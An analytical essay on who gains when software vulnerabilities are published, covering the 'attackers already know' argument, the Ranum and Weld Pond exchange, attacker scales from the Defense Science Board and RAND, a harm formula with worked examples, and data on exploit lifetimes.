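# Elite and Mass Attackers: Who Gains When Dangerous Knowledge Is Published

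## The claim that attackers already know, and the kinds of attacker it covers

People often find flaws in software they did not write. They can keep a flaw secret, report it privately to the software's maker, or make it public. Security specialists call the last option "disclosure", or "full disclosure" when the finder releases every technical detail, sometimes with a program that carries out the attack. Disclosure helps defenders learn what to fix, but it also helps attackers learn what to attack.

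People who publish security flaws often answer the worry about helping attackers by saying that attackers already know about the flaws. If that is right, attackers learn nothing new from publication and only defenders gain. But attackers include intelligence agencies with large budgets, professional criminals, and teenagers who download a program and run it, and they do not all know the same things.

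### The vocabulary, from one flaw in WinRAR

WinRAR is a popular program for packing files into compressed archives and unpacking them. In the summer of 2025 its Windows version contained a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not authorise. This one concerned file paths, the addresses that tell the program where to put each unpacked file. An attacker could prepare an archive that made WinRAR write a file to a place the attacker chose, such as a folder from which Windows would later run it. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to attack. Here it was the doctored archive and the method of making it. An attacker needed an exploit to use the vulnerability, which was present in every copy of the affected versions.

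Attacks using a flaw in WinRAR had begun by July 18, 2025, according to Decipher's *Cybercrime and APT Groups Exploiting WinRAR Bug* (2026). (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat" and means skilled, patient intruders, usually working for a state.) *Update WinRAR tools now*, from the security company ESET, reports that the company's researchers discovered the flaw in use and identified the attackers as RomCom, a group aligned with Russia. The flaw was then a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that attackers use before its public disclosure. Some writers define the term by what the software's maker knows, but the two definitions usually cover the same flaws.

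On July 30 the maker, RARLAB, released version 7.13 with a *patch*, a change to the code that removes the flaw. The flaw was then an *n-day*, meaning that it was public but still usable against any system whose owner had not installed the fix. Many owners evidently had not. SecurityWeek's *APTs, Cybercriminals Widely Exploiting WinRAR Vulnerability* reports that RomCom used the flaw as a zero-day, and that several state-sponsored and cybercrime groups also used it over about six months. *Publication*, or disclosure, makes a vulnerability or other dangerous finding known to everyone, including attackers.

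### Some attackers, or most of them

According to this argument, attackers already have the knowledge, and publication can only give knowledge to people who lack it. Publication would therefore give attackers nothing, and any benefit to defenders would have no downside.

Attackers knew about the WinRAR flaw on July 20, 2025, because RomCom did. One informed attacker is enough to make the argument's first step true, but its conclusion requires nearly every attacker who could use the flaw to know it already. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 10,000 people and groups want to break into computers running some program, and five of them have found a way. Attackers already know, but their *prior knowledge*, the share of the group that holds the finding before publication, is 0.05 percent, and publication offers the flaw to the other 9,995. An earlier WinRAR flaw shows that this gap can be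 real. After researchers published sample attack code for it, analysts spotted more than a hundred different exploits, according to CERT-EU's *WinRAR zero-day exploited in many attacks* (2019).

A weaker version of the claim is that attackers *may* already know. Vidstrom (2002), in *Full Disclosure of Vulnerabilities*, argued that the details may already be circulating in the "computer underground", where nobody will pass them to the maker out of kindness, so publishing them reduces the attackers' advantage. A defender can never rule this out, because the most dangerous intruders do nothing conspicuous. That is a decent reason to warn people, but it doesn't show that the warning does little harm, since it is also possible that nobody else knows about the flaw.

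A narrower form of the argument can still hold: publication would add little harm if the attackers who lack the knowledge could not use it, or would do little damage with it. Counting how many attackers already know cannot show whether either condition is met, because both depend on what the remaining attackers could or would do.

### Ranum and Weld Pond

On July 26, 2000, Marcus Ranum, chief technology officer of the intrusion-detection company Network Flight Recorder, exposed this ambiguity in his keynote at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. *Script Kiddiez Suck* (Ranum, 2000) listed four "myths" of full disclosure. The first was that hackers already know these techniques, so everyone should know them. Ranum answered on his slide, "The hackers do, the script kiddiez did not." A script kiddie, a term Ranum says he coined in the early 1990s, is an attacker who understands little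 about security but downloads the latest tools and runs them against one machine after another until an attack succeeds.

Another of his slides showed how a flaw reaches such people. A latent bug becomes a vulnerability when someone discovers it, writes an exploit and announces the finding. Skilled people then turn the announcement into tools, which script kiddies pick up. A patch comes out along the way, but it protects only the users who install it.

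Ranum made the case at length that October in *The Network Police Blotter* (2000), his column in the system administrators' magazine *;login:*. He granted that some attackers might know of a given bug before its disclosure, but held that their number is "usually fairly small". He thought many published flaws had no prior attackers at all, because researchers had gone looking for them in order to publish. When a flaw did leak among hackers, defenders usually heard of it fairly soon from their own informants. So publication informed attackers much earlier than they would otherwise have learned of a flaw, but defenders only a little earlier.

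The rest of Ranum's case concerned ordinary users, who do not read security mailing lists. He cited a survey by the researcher Dan Farmer in which more than 60 percent of the sites examined ran web servers with documented holes that already had patches. When a finder posts an attack tool, it spreads within hours, and even a careful administrator cannot watch the lists day and night. A finder who wanted to help could announce two or three weeks ahead that a certain product was unsafe, so that users could switch it off. Ranum also argued that defenders did not need working exploits for testing, since a program can check for a vulnerable version without breaking in.

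A researcher at the security firm @stake, writing as Weld Pond, replied within weeks in ZDNet's *Do security holes demand full disclosure?*. He called the speech gutsy and conceded its central point, that without full disclosure fewer script kiddies would deface websites and knock them offline. But he thought something "far worse" would take their place, namely attackers who find vulnerabilities themselves or have the connections to buy them. If everyone kept silent, these attackers could move through networks at will, confident that their knowledge would stay useful for many months.

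Weld Pond's evidence was about software makers. When he reported flaws as a member of L0pht, a hacker group known for publishing them, Microsoft and Lotus had recently produced fixes in about two weeks. He wrote that researchers who told similar companies they did not intend to go public got a very different response. The threat of publication therefore gets secret flaws fixed sooner, and those flaws are most useful to the attackers who can get hold of them. He favoured telling the maker first, said that most researchers already did, and admitted that disclosure does little to make users install patches.

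The word "replaced" weakens his reply, because silence does not turn script kiddies into experts, and the capable attackers are there under either policy. His argument would be stronger if it said that silence lets capable attackers use each flaw for longer. Ranum's argument has a similar weakness. He was sure that defenders soon hear of flaws that attackers hold, but any counterexamples would be flaws that defenders had not heard about. He also conceded that some vendors probably do need to be forced to act, and proposed legal liability instead of publicity.

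Ranum and Weld Pond were mostly talking about different attackers. Ranum focused on how publication helps attackers who could never have found the flaw themselves, while Weld Pond focused on the advantage that secrecy leaves to those who could. Both can be right about the same flaw, in which case the decision to publish depends on how much harm each group does and how fast users patch. In *Full Disclosure?*, Heiser (2001) fairly complained that neither side had brought any economic evidence to a question about costs and benefits.

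Later writers questioned both positions. Vidstrom called script kiddies "only a decoy": they deface websites, whereas the people who steal a company's secrets can write their own exploits without the full details. If so, most of the new attackers that publication creates are a nuisance. Ranum had already partly answered this. Lemos (2000), in *Silence the best security policy*, reported him telling the Black Hat audience that so many script kiddies were attacking networks that defenders struggled to find the serious intruders among them, so even harmless attackers give the dangerous ones cover. Morgenstern and Parker (2002), in *The Realities of Disclosure*, raised a different objection: a vulnerability by itself does not help a script kiddie, who needs a finished exploit, preferably one that takes over the machine automatically. It therefore matters exactly what the finder publishes, since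 a written description and a ready-to-run program both count as "disclosure" but many more people can use the program.

Ranum softened his position somewhat in *Script Kiddiez Suck*, version 2.0, a rewrite of his keynote. He proposed that a neutral third party should receive reports, start a clock for the vendor, and keep a public score of who behaved well. He also expected software to update itself before long, and predicted that hackers would hoard their techniques once any technique that became known stopped working almost immediately. That is close to the world Weld Pond feared, where a few people hold secret flaws, but with far fewer unpatched machines for everybody else to attack.

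### Two scales of attackers

The exchange was about two kinds of attacker, the script kiddie and the expert. Governments and research institutes have since published scales with more levels of attacker, and two of these are detailed enough to use as a starting point.

In 2013 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, sorted attackers into six tiers in the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*. The tiers rise with what an attacker can do about vulnerabilities:

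- Tier I attackers rely on others for the malicious code, the means of delivering it and the plan of attack. The task force identified them with script kiddies.
- Tier II attackers have more experience and can build their own tools, but from publicly known vulnerabilities.
- Tier III attackers discover and use malicious code that nobody else has seen, typically to steal personal and corporate data and sell it to other criminals.
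- Tier IV attackers do similar work in large, organised and well-funded teams, either criminal or state. The task force's example was Flame, a complex piece of spying software that came to light in 2012.
- Tier V attackers are states that *create* vulnerabilities, by tampering with products during design, manufacture or shipping.
- Tier VI attackers are states that combine all this with spies, bribery, blackmail and physical access, and can run many such operations at once.

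The task force drew the scale as a pyramid, with a vast number of parties in the bottom two tiers and a few states in the top two, where it named the United States, China and Russia. Attack toolkits sold for between $40 and $4,000 and let almost anyone exploit a known flaw that the victim had not fixed. Operating in the top two tiers, V and VI, takes billions of dollars and years of work.

The second scale comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five categories of "operational capacity" to specify how well an AI company must protect its models against thieves of different strengths. Each category describes the maximum resources an operation in it can draw on.

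| Category | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Who runs such operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | 1, with limited professional skill | several days | up to $1,000 | nothing | hobbyists; better hackers firing at random |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable | several weeks | up to $10,000 | their own attack infrastructure | individual professionals; capable groups on minor jobs |
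| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million | major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access | well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, rich terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100, in varied professions | a year | up to $10 million | vast infrastructure, legal cover, access to communications networks | leading state groups, many intelligence agencies |
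| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public | years | up to $1 billion | state infrastructure and access built over decades | the most capable states, for a handful of operations |

The budget grows a millionfold and the staff a thousandfold from the lowest level to the highest, but the steps are uneven. OC3 and OC4 operations both have at most $100,000 per person. The OC4 operation also has ten times the people, more time, and things no criminal can buy outright, such as immunity from prosecution at home.

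The categories rate operations, and one attacker can run operations in several categories. The most capable states can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but can mount an OC5 operation only rarely. The budget for one operation also understates the resources a state brings to it, because the state can reuse tools it has already paid for. RAND's researchers still use the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the five definitions unchanged.

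RAND also asked experts to rate how feasible various methods of attack are for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Four of the methods involve software vulnerabilities, and their ratings are directly relevant to which attackers need published information.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
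| Exploiting reported flaws not yet fully patched | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Drawing on a ready supply of zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The chances in the top row are nearly equal. Once a flaw is public and patched, an amateur's chance against a company that is slow to update is not far below a state's. The chances in the bottom row span the whole scale. Together, the rows support Ranum's claim that weak attackers have little chance of using flaws that nobody has told them about, which is the point he and Weld Pond disputed least.

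Each score is the rough likelihood that the most capable actor in a category succeeds in a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary defences. A category with thousands of operations will therefore succeed far more often than its score suggests. The scores reflect the "center of mass" of expert opinion and are not based on measurement. The experts disagreed more about the strong categories than the weak ones, and access to zero-days at scale was among the items that divided them most. The scores in the right-hand columns may also be too low. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. This counts against Ranum's confidence that defenders hear about secret flaws fairly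 soon.

### Elite, middle and mass

Three groups of attacker are enough for the question about publication. The groups depend on whether an attacker could have found the flaw unaided and, if not, how much help the attacker needs to use it. Schemes with six tiers or five categories draw finer distinctions than are necessary here. Tier V and Tier VI, for example, differ in how many operations a state can run at once, which the announcement of a bug in WinRAR hardly affects.

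*Elite attackers* are the few groups, mostly state agencies and their suppliers, that can find new vulnerabilities and build exploits themselves. *Middle-tier attackers* are professional criminals and less capable state groups that rarely find vulnerabilities but can adapt and use those that others have published or sold. *Mass attackers*, or the long tail, are the many attackers who depend on ready-made tools.

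| Group | Defense Science Board | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | state teams in Tier IV; Tiers V and VI | OC4, OC5 |
| Middle | Tiers II and III; most criminal teams in Tier IV | OC2, OC3 |
| Mass | Tier I | OC1 |

The borders between these groups are rough. The task force's executive summary puts Tier II with Tier I because both rely on known vulnerabilities. Here Tier II belongs higher, since someone who can turn a published description into a tool gains from publication in a way that a Tier I attacker does not. The upper border is harder to place. On both scales, the better criminals find some flaws of their own, and RAND gives its OC3 category a 4 for a single zero-day. But OC3 scores only 2 for zero-days at scale, against 4 for OC4, and a steady supply sets the elite apart. A gang that finds at most one flaw a year still belongs in the middle group when it uses flaws found by others.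 Insiders don't fit this division, because a disgruntled employee with a password may not need a vulnerability.

Heiser had described much the same division in 2001, when he wrote that a small core of gurus discovers most bugs, a larger body of programmers writes the exploits, and a crowd of would-be hackers uses them. In these terms, Ranum complained about the mass group and Weld Pond feared the elite, while the wealthy criminals he described as buyers fall in the middle. Neither man said much about professionals who can read an advisory and write the exploit themselves.

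### Skill, money, patience, aims and numbers

Readers of any single scale may assume that its top group has more of everything. RAND acknowledges that it combines funding, expertise, workforce, prior access and infrastructure into one scale for convenience. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022) sensibly lists attackers' motivations separately from their sophistication.

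Skill is the ability to find a flaw or make an exploit work. Using either against a real target also takes practised *know-how*, which a text does not fully convey. Money can partly replace skill, as it did for the weakest attackers, who could buy a $40 toolkit, and for Weld Pond's buyers at the other end of the market. RAND gives $500,000 as an example of what an analyst might estimate for an exploit that runs an attacker's code through the Chrome browser. At that price, one exploit would take half of an OC3 operation's budget and cost far more than an OC2 operation could afford.

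An attacker's patience, meaning how long they can wait for a result, determines how long a flaw stays secret, because each use risks exposing it. Their aims determine who gets hurt and whether anyone notices. For example, a spy wants to read mail without being detected, while a vandal wants attention. The number of attackers in a group affects the total harm the group does, and more skilled groups are smaller.

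In two cases in 2000, attackers who had hardly any skill and showed no sign of patience caused very large damage. In February, attackers flooded eight major internet sites, including Yahoo and eBay, with so much traffic that the sites stopped working. Lemos reported that the attacks used tools written by a German hacker called Mixter. Ranum observed in his ;login: column that many of the people accused in such cases did not understand how their tools worked, and he put the cost of these attacks and that year's ILOVEYOU virus in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

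The other case is the task force's own example of a top-tier operation. Between 1976 and 1984, Soviet agents got sixteen doctored IBM typewriters into the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad, where a hidden device sent nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. Even after a tip from an allied service, about 25 engineers at the National Security Agency, working six days a week with X-rays, needed months to find the modification. The operation took skill, money and eight years of patience, and all of its harm came from what the Soviet Union read.

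A crude method also doesn't prove that the attacker is unskilled. The Defense Science Board noted that states use the simplest technique that works, partly to hide among the many low-level attacks and partly to keep their better methods secret. Its task force also found that the Pentagon's own test teams always got into military networks with Tier I and Tier II methods. An elite attacker may therefore hold a zero-day for years and still break in through a published flaw.

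## A model of what publication gives each kind of attacker

Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system is safe only if it can withstand people who know how it works. Soldiers and spies learn that loose lips sink ships, meaning that disclosure helps the enemy. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Peter Swire tried to explain how both could be right. Swire was a law professor who had spent two years on privacy and computer security policy in the Clinton White House. He thought that the two groups faced different kinds of attack.

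### First attacks and repeated attacks

Swire's main example was a pit in a path, hidden under leaves, with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The pit works well against the first trespasser but badly against one who has already escaped it, and it stops working once somebody tells everyone else where it is. Secrecy therefore protects a defender best when attackers can try only once, learn little from trying, and cannot pass on what they learn.

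People who attack software have a large advantage over the trespasser. Suppose a program has twelve ways in, and the designer has put traps on eleven of them that freeze the program for good. An attacker with only one copy has good reason not to try, but an attacker with many copies can lose eleven and keep going, while hackers elsewhere do the same and post their results. Swire compared them with video game players, who publish guides to a new game's secrets almost as soon as it comes out. Attempts also take little effort. The US military was then reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers.

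Some secrets survive repeated attacks. People filmed by a hidden camera do not discover it, and a defender can change a password, which makes the old one useless. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire on a Princeton technology policy blog, argued that defenders should choose their secrets carefully. A key is a good secret because each user can have a different one and replace it, whereas a system's design is hard to vary. By that standard, a vulnerability in popular software is a very poor secret because every copy has it.

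Swire's reasoning suggests that somebody will eventually find such a flaw, but it doesn't settle how many other attackers will then learn of it. Easy communication means that knowledge can spread quickly, but a hacker who makes money from an attack has good reason to keep quiet. Security specialists told Swire that the spread was often surprisingly slow, and that a script kiddie with a step-by-step recipe might get stuck if step 23 failed. He advised defenders at war to assume that the enemy knows every flaw they themselves know of, but thought that many systems would never face such a capable opponent. He had no data on how fast attacks spread. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* later provided some, finding that full disclosure speeds up attacks and spreads them more widely.

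### Are attackers like an efficient market?

In 2004 Swire announced a rewritten version in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a message to a mailing list for people who publish security flaws. The new article sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises it.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
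|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | public domain | open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | military | information sharing |

"Information sharing" covers cases such as the FBI passing a lead to the CIA, where leaking the information and withholding it would both do harm. People who publish software flaws usually place themselves in the open source cell. They belong there only if attackers gain little from publication. The claim that attackers already know about the flaws would, if true, guarantee this.

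Swire compared that claim with the strong form of the efficient markets hypothesis, the theory that share prices already reflect all information, including private information. If hackers were that efficient, they would learn nothing from an announcement. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, replied that the claim need not be so strong, because attackers may need only enough information to do their work. He added that it is hard to know how good the underground market in such information is. Swire accepted in a comment that there is less reason not to disclose to the extent that hackers can manage with incomplete information. But both men were treating attackers as a single market. A dealer who sells a secret flaw to one agency for a high price has a reason to keep it from hobbyists, so the richest buyers can be well supplied with information that almost no other attacker has.

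Dave Aitel, of the security firm Immunity, was much ruder in *Security & Obscurity* (2004). He said that Swire had confused two meanings of "attack". Researchers who attack a program usually study a copy on their own machines, as often as they like, without touching anybody's network. Aitel thought this made the comparison with physical defences worthless. But it strengthens Swire's conclusion about software, because an attacker can do all the learning before attacking a real target. It weakens a more hopeful part of Swire's model, in which repeated attacks also teach the defender what to fix, because a defender learns nothing from an attack on a copy on somebody else's machine.

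Swire and Aitel also disagreed about how hard flaws are to find. Programmers had told Swire that finding them takes considerable work and expertise. Aitel answered that most people who do it earn between what a petrol station attendant and a first-year lawyer earn, so it is "about that 'hard'". Neither remark is a measurement, and a salary shows only the cost of hiring a searcher, which is less than the cost of finding a particular flaw.

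### Would the attacker have had the knowledge anyway?

In 2019 AI researchers were also arguing about disclosure. OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that generates text, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Researchers who released similar programs defended doing so with an argument from computer security, that malicious people could easily build one themselves. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubted that this argument applied as readily to AI, and listed the factors it depends on.

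Shevlane and Dafoe use the term *counterfactual possession* for when an attacker would get the knowledge even without the publication. The attacker might discover it, hear it from another attacker, or read it in somebody else's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the possibility of somebody else's paper when deciding whether to publish. If every researcher reasons that a rival will soon publish anyway, everybody publishes, so they suggest researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is sensible advice about norms, but a rival's paper still affects how much difference any one announcement makes.

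An attacker who receives the knowledge must also be able to use it, which depends on what Shevlane and Dafoe call *absorption and application capacity*. Some attackers will never read the publication or will not understand it. Some publications contain everything an attack requires, but others are useful only to readers who also have money, equipment and know-how. Even defensive research can help an attacker, since the design of a detector shows what to avoid.

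The attackers who gain most are therefore those capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". Its limits depend on what the finder releases. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had an insight, the zone extends upward to include very capable attackers. A ready-made exploit extends it downward to script kiddies. For an ordinary written description of a software flaw, the zone is roughly the middle tier. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers, as people do when they argue that a state could have done the research itself.

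Similar factors decide what defenders gain. They may already know the information or be unable to use it. Otherwise, the benefit depends on how many more people start working on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that defenders far outnumber attackers and can read the forums and study the toolkits through which attackers share techniques. The sharing that Swire counted against secrecy therefore also helps defenders somewhat.

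### A formula

Swire rated his factors only as high or low, and Shevlane and Dafoe put no numbers on theirs. A simple formula makes it possible to add the effects up, at some cost in realism. It needs four numbers for each group of attackers and two for the systems under attack:

- *n* is the number of attackers in the group.
- *h* is the harm that one able attacker does per unit of exposure. An able attacker has the knowledge and can use it.
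- *p* is the group's prior knowledge, from 0 if nobody knows to 1 if everybody does. The formula counts everyone who already knows as able.
- *a* is the share of the newly informed who can use what they have learned.
- *E0* and *E1* are the exposure without and with publication. *Exposure* is the number of systems open to the attack multiplied by the time they stay open.

Adding up the groups gives:

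Harm without publication = sum of *n* · *h* · *p* · *E0*

Harm with publication = sum of *n* · *h* · [*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*] · *E1*

The bracket is the share of the group that can attack after publication: those who already knew, *p*, plus the fraction *a* of those who did not. Publication can only raise this share, but it can still reduce harm because a patch lowers exposure.

The security writer Bruce Schneier described a similar idea of exposure in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (2001). He described a graph of danger against time and called the area under it the "Window of Exposure". He wrote that the danger never falls to zero because a great many computers are unpatched. For the same reason, *E1* is always above zero. Schneier's graph shows danger as a single quantity, whereas the formula separates the number of open systems from the number of attackers who can get in.

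For one group on its own, publication reduces harm only if *E1*/*E0* is smaller than *p*/[*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*]. If every attacker in the group already knows the finding, *p* is 1, this threshold is also 1, and any fall in exposure reduces harm. The same holds if some attackers know and none of the others could use the information, so that *a* is 0. "Attackers already know" can succeed as a defence of publishing only in these two cases. If nobody in the group knows and some could use the finding, the threshold is 0, and publication increases the harm from that group however fast people patch.

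### An invented example

All the numbers below are invented. Suppose exposure is 1 if the finder stays silent and 0.2 if the finder publishes and most users install a patch.

| Group | *n* | *h* | *p* | *a* | Harm without publication | Harm with publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 20 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 380 |
| Middle | 500 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 100 | 510 |
| Mass | 50,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 20 |
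| Total | | | | | 1,100 | 910 |

Before publication, ten of the twenty elite attackers know the flaw. Publication informs the other ten, and nine of them can use it, which makes nineteen able attackers. But each attacker's exposure falls to a fifth of its former level, so the harm the elite group does falls by more than half. In the middle group, ten of the 500 attackers know the flaw before publication. Half of the remaining 490 can use the published description, which brings the number of able attackers to 255. This increase of more than twenty-five times outweighs the fall in exposure, and the group's harm rises from 100 to 510. A thousand mass attackers also become able, but they do little damage.

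Total harm falls by 17 percent, so publication is worthwhile. But the middle group's share of the harm rises from 9 percent to 56 percent, and the people who benefit from publication may be quite different from those it harms. If the elite group spies on ministries and the middle group extorts money from hospitals, publication makes the ministries safer but increases harm to the hospitals.

Publication reduces harm in this model even though only 20 of the 50,520 attackers, about 0.04 percent, knew about the flaw beforehand. This is because half of those 20 belong to the group that does the most damage per attacker. So a tiny share of informed attackers is not enough to rule out publication.

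Now change one number at a time.

| Change | Harm without publication | Harm with publication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,100 | 910 |
| *a* for the mass group rises from 0.02 to 0.5 | 1,100 | 1,390 |
| *p* for the elite group falls from 0.5 to 0 | 100 | 890 |

The first change might happen because the finder releases a program that anyone can run. Half of the mass group, or 25,000 people, can now attack. Each still does very little harm, but together they do 500 units instead of 20, and publication becomes a mistake. The break-even point is an *a* of 0.21. Announcing a flaw can thus reduce harm while releasing a tool for the same flaw increases it, so Morgenstern and Parker's distinction between a vulnerability and a finished exploit matters a good deal in practice. Swire described a researcher, Richard Smith, who already worked this way, explaining flaws to professionals in terms too general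 for most hackers to turn into an attack. A defender of releasing tools could answer that they frighten people into patching, but in this example that would have to cut exposure from 0.2 to below 0.16 before publication with the tool was better than silence.

In the second change, no elite attacker knows the flaw. Silence is then nearly harmless, and publication multiplies the harm almost ninefold. Rescorla (2004) made the underlying point on a cryptography mailing list, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* If a well-meaning researcher finds a bug and tells nobody, there is no reason to expect break-ins from it until attackers find it themselves or someone else discloses it. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, likewise said that some flaws pose little or no danger to the public until somebody publishes them with an exploit. With the other numbers unchanged, publication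 reduces harm only if *p* for the elite group is above about 0.4, or at least nine groups out of twenty.

The finder rarely knows how many elite groups already know about a flaw. A *p* of 0.5 could describe a flaw that half the elite groups know, or an average over many flaws, half of them known to all twenty groups and half known to none. Publication cuts harm from 2,100 to 930 for a flaw that all twenty know, but raises it from 100 to 890 for a flaw that none know. Publishing everything gives an average harm of 910, as in the original example, and publishing nothing gives 1,100. Publishing only the known flaws would lower the average to 515, but the finder would have to be able to tell the two kinds apart. In this example, better estimates of prior knowledge therefore reduce harm more than publishing everything instead of nothing does.

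Prior knowledge also changes with time. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) contains a hypothetical case in which researchers know that attackers will need at least nine months to discover a flaw and at least a year to have a working exploit, but cannot predict whether they will ever succeed. In that case *p* is zero for nine months and uncertain afterwards. A single value of *p* must be an average over the whole period of silence, and it will be higher the longer the silence lasts.

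### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts all the harm done through a flaw as extra harm, but attackers have limited time, and criminals who adopt a new exploit may stop using an old one. If all 500 middle-tier attackers were already occupied, the new flaw might change who their victims are without adding many. Similarly, an elite attacker who loses a zero-day may switch to another held in reserve. The formula can therefore overstate both the harm that publication causes and the harm that it prevents.

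The model also leaves out deterrence, since *n* and *h* stay the same whatever attackers expect. eWeek's *How Sharing Thwarts Hacks* reports an argument by Stuart Schechter and Michael Smith of Harvard that attackers will tend to avoid companies known to share data about attacks. An attacker who has spent time or money on an exploit for common software does not want one victim to warn the others. This should most deter attackers who have put a lot of time or money into an exploit, and hardly deter those using a free, well-known tool at all.

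A fixed *h* is a rough average in any case. In the thread *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, one reader of Rescorla's paper objected that a small group with a secret flaw could release a self-spreading worm like Code Red or Slammer instead of attacking by hand. One catastrophic attacker among thousands of petty ones would skew the average in the same way.

The model's most serious omission is probably the pressure that publication puts on vendors. Weld Pond argued that companies fix flaws sooner when they expect publicity, so *E0* depends on what finders have done in the past. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, found the same mechanism outside computing. The owner of a chemical plant would pay for repairs after a terrorist attack but probably not for all the medical care and lost business nearby, so the owner will spend too little on protection unless outsiders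 know enough to complain. Public reports on weak defences at American nuclear power plants helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards.

Their other example is a 2005 paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu on how terrorists could poison the dairy supply. Wein and Liu published it months after presenting the analysis to government and industry, although officials at the US health department had tried to stop them. Shapiro and Siegel observe that the objection made sense only if the dairy industry had still not dealt with the weaknesses, which Wein and Liu considered relatively easy to fix. Applied to that paper alone, the formula might well favour silence, but it would leave out how the decision affects the next industry to receive a private warning.

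### Findings that nobody can patch

In the original example, publication reduces exposure by 80 percent. If it did not reduce exposure at all, *E1* would also be 1 and harm with publication would be 4,550, more than four times the harm under silence. Publication and silence do equal harm when *E1* is about 0.24. When *E1* equals *E0*, publication cannot reduce harm whatever the other numbers are, because it never lowers the share of attackers able to use the finding. Swire had reached the same conclusion without a formula, arguing that if defenders have already patched everything they can, disclosing a remaining flaw tells more hackers how to exploit it and improves nothing.

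Software is unusually easy to repair. As Shevlane and Dafoe point out, a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Many programs then update themselves over the internet, and the owner of a website can fix the site for every visitor at once. The disclosure practices that developed around software depend on repairs being this easy.

In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He wrote that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. That would mean changing the locks by hand, building by building, and the owners would lose a convenience they had paid for. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing a flaw usually leads to a cheap repair in computer security, but not in locksmithing.

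Other findings are harder still to defend against. Scientists have never produced a vaccine for some viruses, including HIV, so research on how to make a dangerous virus may give defenders little to work with. Publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs but would not have helped anyone build shelters. More recently, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's trust in voices they recognise, which a software update cannot fix. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI research to be less suited to open publication than software flaws are. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which applies their factors to the release of whole AI models, treats that conclusion as tentative because the balance varies with the model, its uses and the parts released.

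Defenders can do something about most findings. A landlord who reads about the master-key attack can take the most sensitive rooms off the master system, and a company can require its staff to call back before they transfer money. Such measures lower *E1* a little for those who hear the warning and are able to act on it. In the invented example, these measures would have to remove about three-quarters of the exposure before publication did less harm than silence.

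## What the best attackers know before publication

In the invented example, publication did less harm than silence only if at least nine of the twenty elite groups already knew the flaw. Researchers can't survey intelligence agencies about a real flaw, so they have measured *rediscovery*, which happens when a second party independently finds a vulnerability that someone else already knows. If rediscovery is common, a researcher who finds a flaw has reason to suspect that some agency found it earlier, but if it is rare, an agency could know hundreds of secret flaws without knowing that one.

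### A private stock of exploits

Outsiders rarely see the kind of exploit stock that an elite attacker keeps. In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed records of 207 exploits from a group of vulnerability researchers they called BUSBY to hide its identity. Some of BUSBY's members had worked for states, and states used many of its products. The records covered 2002 to 2016 and left out about 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share.

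Ablon and Bogart called an exploit dead once someone else had made its flaw public. They had the necessary dates for 127 exploits, many of which were still alive when the study ended. Averaging only the dead ones would have underestimated how long exploits last, so they used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a trial. They estimated an average life of 6.9 years (95 percent confidence interval: 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter of the exploits died within about eighteen months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

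They also asked what share of a stock of exploits other people would find and disclose in a given period. The median loss was 5.76 percent a year for an owner who removes dead exploits once a year, and 0.87 percent per 90-day period for one who removes them every 90 days. Over the whole fourteen years, about 40 percent of the exploits died.

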